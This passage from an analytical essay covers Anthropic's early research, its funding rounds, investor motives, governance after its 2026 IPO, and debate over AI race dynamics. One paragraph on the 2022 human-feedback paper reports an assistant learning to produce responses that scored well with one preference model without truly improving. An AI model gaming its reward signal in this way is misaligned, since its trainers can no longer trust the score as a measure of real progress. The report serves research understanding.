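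The interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), appeared the same month. It studied transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, but with at most two layers instead of GPT-3's 96. These models also had no MLP layers, only "attention heads", the parts that move information from one word to another.

In one-layer models, most heads did little more than copy earlier words to places where they might plausibly come next. Two-layer models developed what Elhage and colleagues named "induction heads". If "Ralph Smith" has appeared in a text and "Ralph" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ralph" and makes the word that followed it, "Smith", more likely. The model can thus pick up a pattern from its input without further training. The mechanism needs two layers because one head has to prepare information that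 another head uses.

The paper was a real advance in understanding, but a long way from explaining a large model. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers a "major weakness". The paper also fits awkwardly with the case for scale, since a university could have afforded to train models this small. Olah defended such work as giving researchers a sound basis for studying larger systems, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that a forthcoming paper would show induction heads to be partly relevant in much larger models.

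Bai, Jones and colleagues published the paper on human feedback, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in April 2022. Paid workers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers used these choices to train a "preference model", which scores responses as a person might, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores. They repeated the process about once a week with fresh data.

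The two aims conflicted. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, but training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem. The method also made small models worse at standard language tests and large ones better. Bai and colleagues pointed out that safety researchers who worked only with small models could therefore reach wrong conclusions. This result supports the founders' argument better than anything they had in 2021, because it concerns a safety technique and not just a skill such as arithmetic.

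In another experiment, the researchers split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model began to give the assistant higher scores than the second did. The assistant was learning to produce responses that scored well with that particular model, and beyond that point a rising score was a poor guide to whether the assistant was improving.

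OpenAI and Google had recently published similar work. This kind of training was good for business. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without it, because it made models easier to use as well as less harmful. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human ratings for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI system to train for harmlessness.

### The Series B

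The $580 million Series B of April 2022 came eleven months after the Series A and was more than four times as large. If the company was spending $30 million a year on its cluster and $12 million on staff, the first $124 million would have lasted about three years, so it probably raised more because it wanted to spend faster. Anthropic, which then had around 40 employees, said the new money would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of models that need a lot of computing.

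The stated purpose had changed little since 2021, and the company still mentioned no product. It cited its work on sudden jumps in ability as proof that researchers had to study safety at scale, although the first progress it listed, in interpretability, came from small models. For the Series H of May 2026, Anthropic (2026) again listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of the money, but followed it with computing power to meet customer demand and the expansion of its products.

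Two of Bankman-Fried's close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, joined him in the round. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research were already investors and had been able to watch the company for a year. Their decision to invest again suggests they were satisfied, though early investors often buy into later rounds simply to limit their dilution.

Anthropic's 2021 list of investors ended with "and others", but its 2022 list did not. This makes it somewhat more likely that Moskovitz and Schmidt, who are missing from the 2022 list, did not invest in the Series B. They may still have invested, because a company need not name every buyer in an announcement, and Forge's larger total for the Series B suggests that Anthropic sold more of those shares later.

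## Did funding an AI company to make AI safer work?

Jaan Tallinn feared AI, yet he bought shares in companies that build it. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (April 2023), he explained that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". If an AI company is going to sell shares anyway, it is better that people who worry about the technology own them. A shareholder can also use his voice in the company to argue for caution, and try to invest in a way that doesn't speed the company up.

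This reasoning holds only if less careful investors were ready to fill the round, early shareholders keep some influence as the company grows, and the company doesn't speed up a race between AI developers. Critics reply that the round helped create another competitor at the frontier, and that every extra competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Tallinn shared this worry, telling Semafor it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "this is proliferation".

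An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety". The idea is that if one company builds AI carefully and still succeeds commercially, its competitors will have to compete on safety too.

### Would less careful investors have filled the round?

Suppose, for simplicity, that all $124 million came from people worried about AI, and that without them other investors would have supplied three quarters of it. Then $93 million of the round changed only who owned the shares, and the remaining $31 million was extra money for Anthropic.

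That split matters because two common defences of the round conflict. If other investors would have supplied all the money, the actual ones did not speed Anthropic up, but they can't take credit for its safety research either. If nobody else would have paid, they made the research possible but also added a competitor to the race.

There is little evidence of what others would have done. Eric Schmidt bought shares in 2021 without any known tie to effective altruism, and by April 2023 Google had invested $300 million, so investors with ordinary motives existed. But in 2021 Anthropic had no product and said it would concentrate on research. Sam Bankman-Fried, who led the next round, was a prominent effective altruist, so the Series B is weak evidence of how investors with ordinary motives saw the company.

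Accounts also differ on who made the first approach. Forbes reports that Dario Amodei approached several possible investors, including Tallinn, which suggests that Tallinn had competition. According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. In that case, Tallinn may have made the money easier to raise.

Even successful displacement has a limited effect, because an investor who misses a deal keeps his money and can put it into a rival, or into the same company a year later. Displacement also depends on a fixed number of shares being for sale, but a company that wants to buy more computing power can sell more shares.

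By 2026 Anthropic was raising more money than any group of donors worried about AI could have provided. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, reports that the company sold about 980 million shares to the public at $83 each that November, for $81.3 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. The total of $107.3 billion was about 865 times the Series A. Institutions had reportedly placed orders for about $400 billion.

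### How much influence did the early investors keep?

Tallinn had influence at the start. He turned down a board seat because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute, as he later told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who became a director. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

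This influence soon appeared limited. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months, and Anthropic did not sign it. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn, whose preferred candidate sat on the board, said he was disappointed.

His stake has also shrunk as a share of the company. The Series A investors bought about a fifth of Anthropic in 2021. Their 48.6 million shares became about 486 million if, as inferred, the stock split ten for one. Stanciuc's report supports that inference, because the $83 offer price was about 41 percent above what investors paid in May 2026, which fits only if each old share became ten. At $83 a share the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, including those promised but not yet issued.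 All the Series A shares together are therefore now about 2.7 percent of Anthropic.

The voting rules matter more than the percentages. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, sets them out from the company's prospectus:

| Holder | Claim on profits | General vote | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders' single Class F share | None | 50.1% | Decides three of seven |
| All Class A shares, including those sold to the public | Yes | 49.9% together | Cannot outvote the founders |
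| Class N shares, held by Amazon, Google and others | Yes | None | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects four of seven |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was due to take over the right to fill Muehlhauser's seat, has been able to elect a majority of the board since February 2026. It has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

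Early investors who kept their shares presumably hold Class A stock. They can sell it, criticise the company in public, or call a founder, but they cannot win a vote the founders oppose, even if every other Class A holder votes with them. They also have no part in choosing the trustees.

The same rules apply to much larger shareholders. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4 percent, but neither has a general vote. The arrangement depends on a handful of trustees whom no shareholder elects. If they care about safety and are willing to overrule management, it could protect the early investors' original purpose better than those investors' own votes would have.

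Tallinn's account is less hopeful. By April 2026, he told Hsu, each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and events moved so quickly that he found it hard to follow them from outside the San Francisco area. He said he had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision that month to hold back Claude Mythos, its most capable model at the time. He also said he doesn't think he can make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do.

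### Did Anthropic speed up a race?

Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once had a plan for avoiding a race. DeepMind would build up a comfortable lead, then pause to make its systems safer. The pause could last only as long as the lead, whether that was eighteen months or three. Tallinn said the plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and others, because people and ideas move between companies and keep any one of them from getting far ahead.

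That is a striking statement from Anthropic's first lead investor, though it is only partly a criticism of the 2021 round. OpenAI had already built GPT-3. Amodei had pushed forward the language models that led to ChatGPT, and would presumably have continued that work if he had stayed at OpenAI. So Anthropic's founding split a strong team as well as adding a competitor. The clearer drawback is that any joint slowdown now needs one more company's agreement.

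Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. He called the decision on Mythos the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves, and hoped it would ease the pressure on other AI companies. But delaying a release mainly affects customers and competitors. The company can still use the model internally to build the next one, which is the kind of acceleration that worries Tallinn most.

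Anthropic's financial commitments now make it harder for the company to slow down, because it needs growing revenue to meet them, whatever its founders believe. Zinner counts about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The 2021 investors backed a company that spent tens of millions of dollars a year on computing and owed its customers nothing.

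If the "race to the top" were working, competitors would be spending more on safety because Anthropic does. Tallinn offered some support for this mechanism. He said that many talented researchers take the dangers of AI seriously, so a company whose leader dismisses those dangers finds it harder to recruit, and he thought this partly explained the billions that Mark Zuckerberg paid to attract staff to Meta. However, Tallinn also put the world's annual spending on AI infrastructure and training at about $1 trillion and its spending on safety research at less than $1 billion. Both numbers are rough, and much of the trillion pays for data centres that serve customers, but a ratio above a thousand to one is hard to reconcile with intense competition over safety.

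Technical safety research may do harm as well as good. Tallinn told Hsu that many of the methods safety researchers developed have also helped make AI more capable, so a funder can be fairly sure of having an effect but much less sure that the effect is good. Anthropic's early work on human feedback is an example of such research.

Leading AI companies recently seem to be at least discussing limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in early December. Kaplan agreed that this measure, called pretraining loss, has stayed useful for years. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding, so it misses whatever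 that stage adds. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier.

His objections are reasonable, and they also leave Anthropic without a limit for now. A race to the top would be easier to believe in if the exchange ended with a rule both companies accepted.

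### The investors' verdicts

Tallinn gave his first public verdict in April 2023, less than two years after the round, when he told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He complained that people at AI companies were privately concerned but publicly avoided any step that would address the problem. He still thought Anthropic "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". But he objected that even a careful company was handling something too dangerous, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a new model.

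Such a cap would be hard to set. According to Dina, an Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A cap at 10²⁶, a threshold in several American AI rules, would therefore have allowed most of them, even though it is about 300 times what GPT-3 needed.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in early 2025. The transfer is weak evidence of what they thought of the company, since the nonprofit still stood to benefit if Anthropic succeeded. But it did mean that Moskovitz, who funds many of the organisations that criticise AI companies, no longer owned the stake himself.

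By 2026, part of the AI safety community had turned against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, one of its researchers, resigned in September and accused it of recklessness. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A company can take more precautions than its rivals and still be the most likely to build a dangerous system if it is furthest ahead, so these researchers don't necessarily think Anthropic is the least careful.

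On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause even if others did not. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn. Some signatories want AI to develop faster, so a signature does not necessarily indicate fear of AI. The next day, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on self-improving AI.

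As the shares began trading, Moskovitz said in a New York Times statement, which Matrice Jacobine reproduces, that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He also called on Anthropic and every other company at the frontier to slow down. Dario Amodei had a similar worry about the technology, and that month he called for "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

Tallinn went further in an interview with the BBC in early December. He said he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under control, and that no government had understood what was coming. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he wanted a moratorium on training new models because he fears they could start to improve themselves without human help. Under his proposal, people could keep using existing models.

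Some critics see calls for AI regulation as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead. A moratorium that left current models on sale could benefit a company that has some of the best ones, but it would probably not benefit Tallinn as a shareholder, because investors value Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars largely for what they expect it to build next. He had also been asking for limits since 2023, when the company was much smaller.

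The investors and Amodei disagree less about the danger than about what one company should do. Tallinn himself told Hsu that if one company slowed down alone, it would just drop out of the race while the others continued. On that view, Anthropic can fairly ask for rules that bind everyone before it stops. But investors could have made the same argument in 2021, and it implies that funding a single careful company could never have done more than add a better-informed participant to the race and perhaps an advocate for regulation.

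### What the shares are worth

As an investment, the Series A was very successful. Forbes estimates that Tallinn put about $60 million into the Series A and Series B together. His shares were worth $18.3 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17, or about 305 times what he paid.

The return on the Series A alone must be higher than 305 times, because Series B shares cost more. Forge's 2021 price, adjusted for the split, is just under 26 cents, and the first-day price of $97.17 is about 379 times that. At the first-day price, Forbes's estimate of $18.3 billion for Tallinn's stake equals about 188 million shares. Even if he bought them all in the Series A, they cost him only $48 million. So he probably supplied less than two fifths of the round, provided that Forbes is right about his stake and that he has not sold or given away many shares.

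These values change quickly. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the share price fell to $73.85 in the week after the listing. At that price, Tallinn's stake would have been worth about $14 billion. The price then recovered. On the morning of 4 December, the shares were down 5.45 percent at $114.44, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin, so they had closed at about $121 the day before. They ended the day up 4.1 percent, according to 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), an AI-written summary of that day's trading. That works out at about $126 a share and nearly $24 billion for Tallinn.

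If much of this money goes to AI safety, it may be the round's largest contribution to the field. At Forbes's figure, Tallinn's stake alone would cover the world's spending on safety research for more than eighteen years, based on his upper estimate of $1 billion a year. He already gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's shares could add any gains of their own.

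Money on this scale may arrive too late. Tallinn told Hsu that he expects the critical developments within years rather than decades, and new research groups need time to hire people and produce results. Until the funders sell their shares, their budgets also depend on Anthropic's share price, so the slowdown that Tallinn and Moskovitz are asking for could reduce the money available for safety research.
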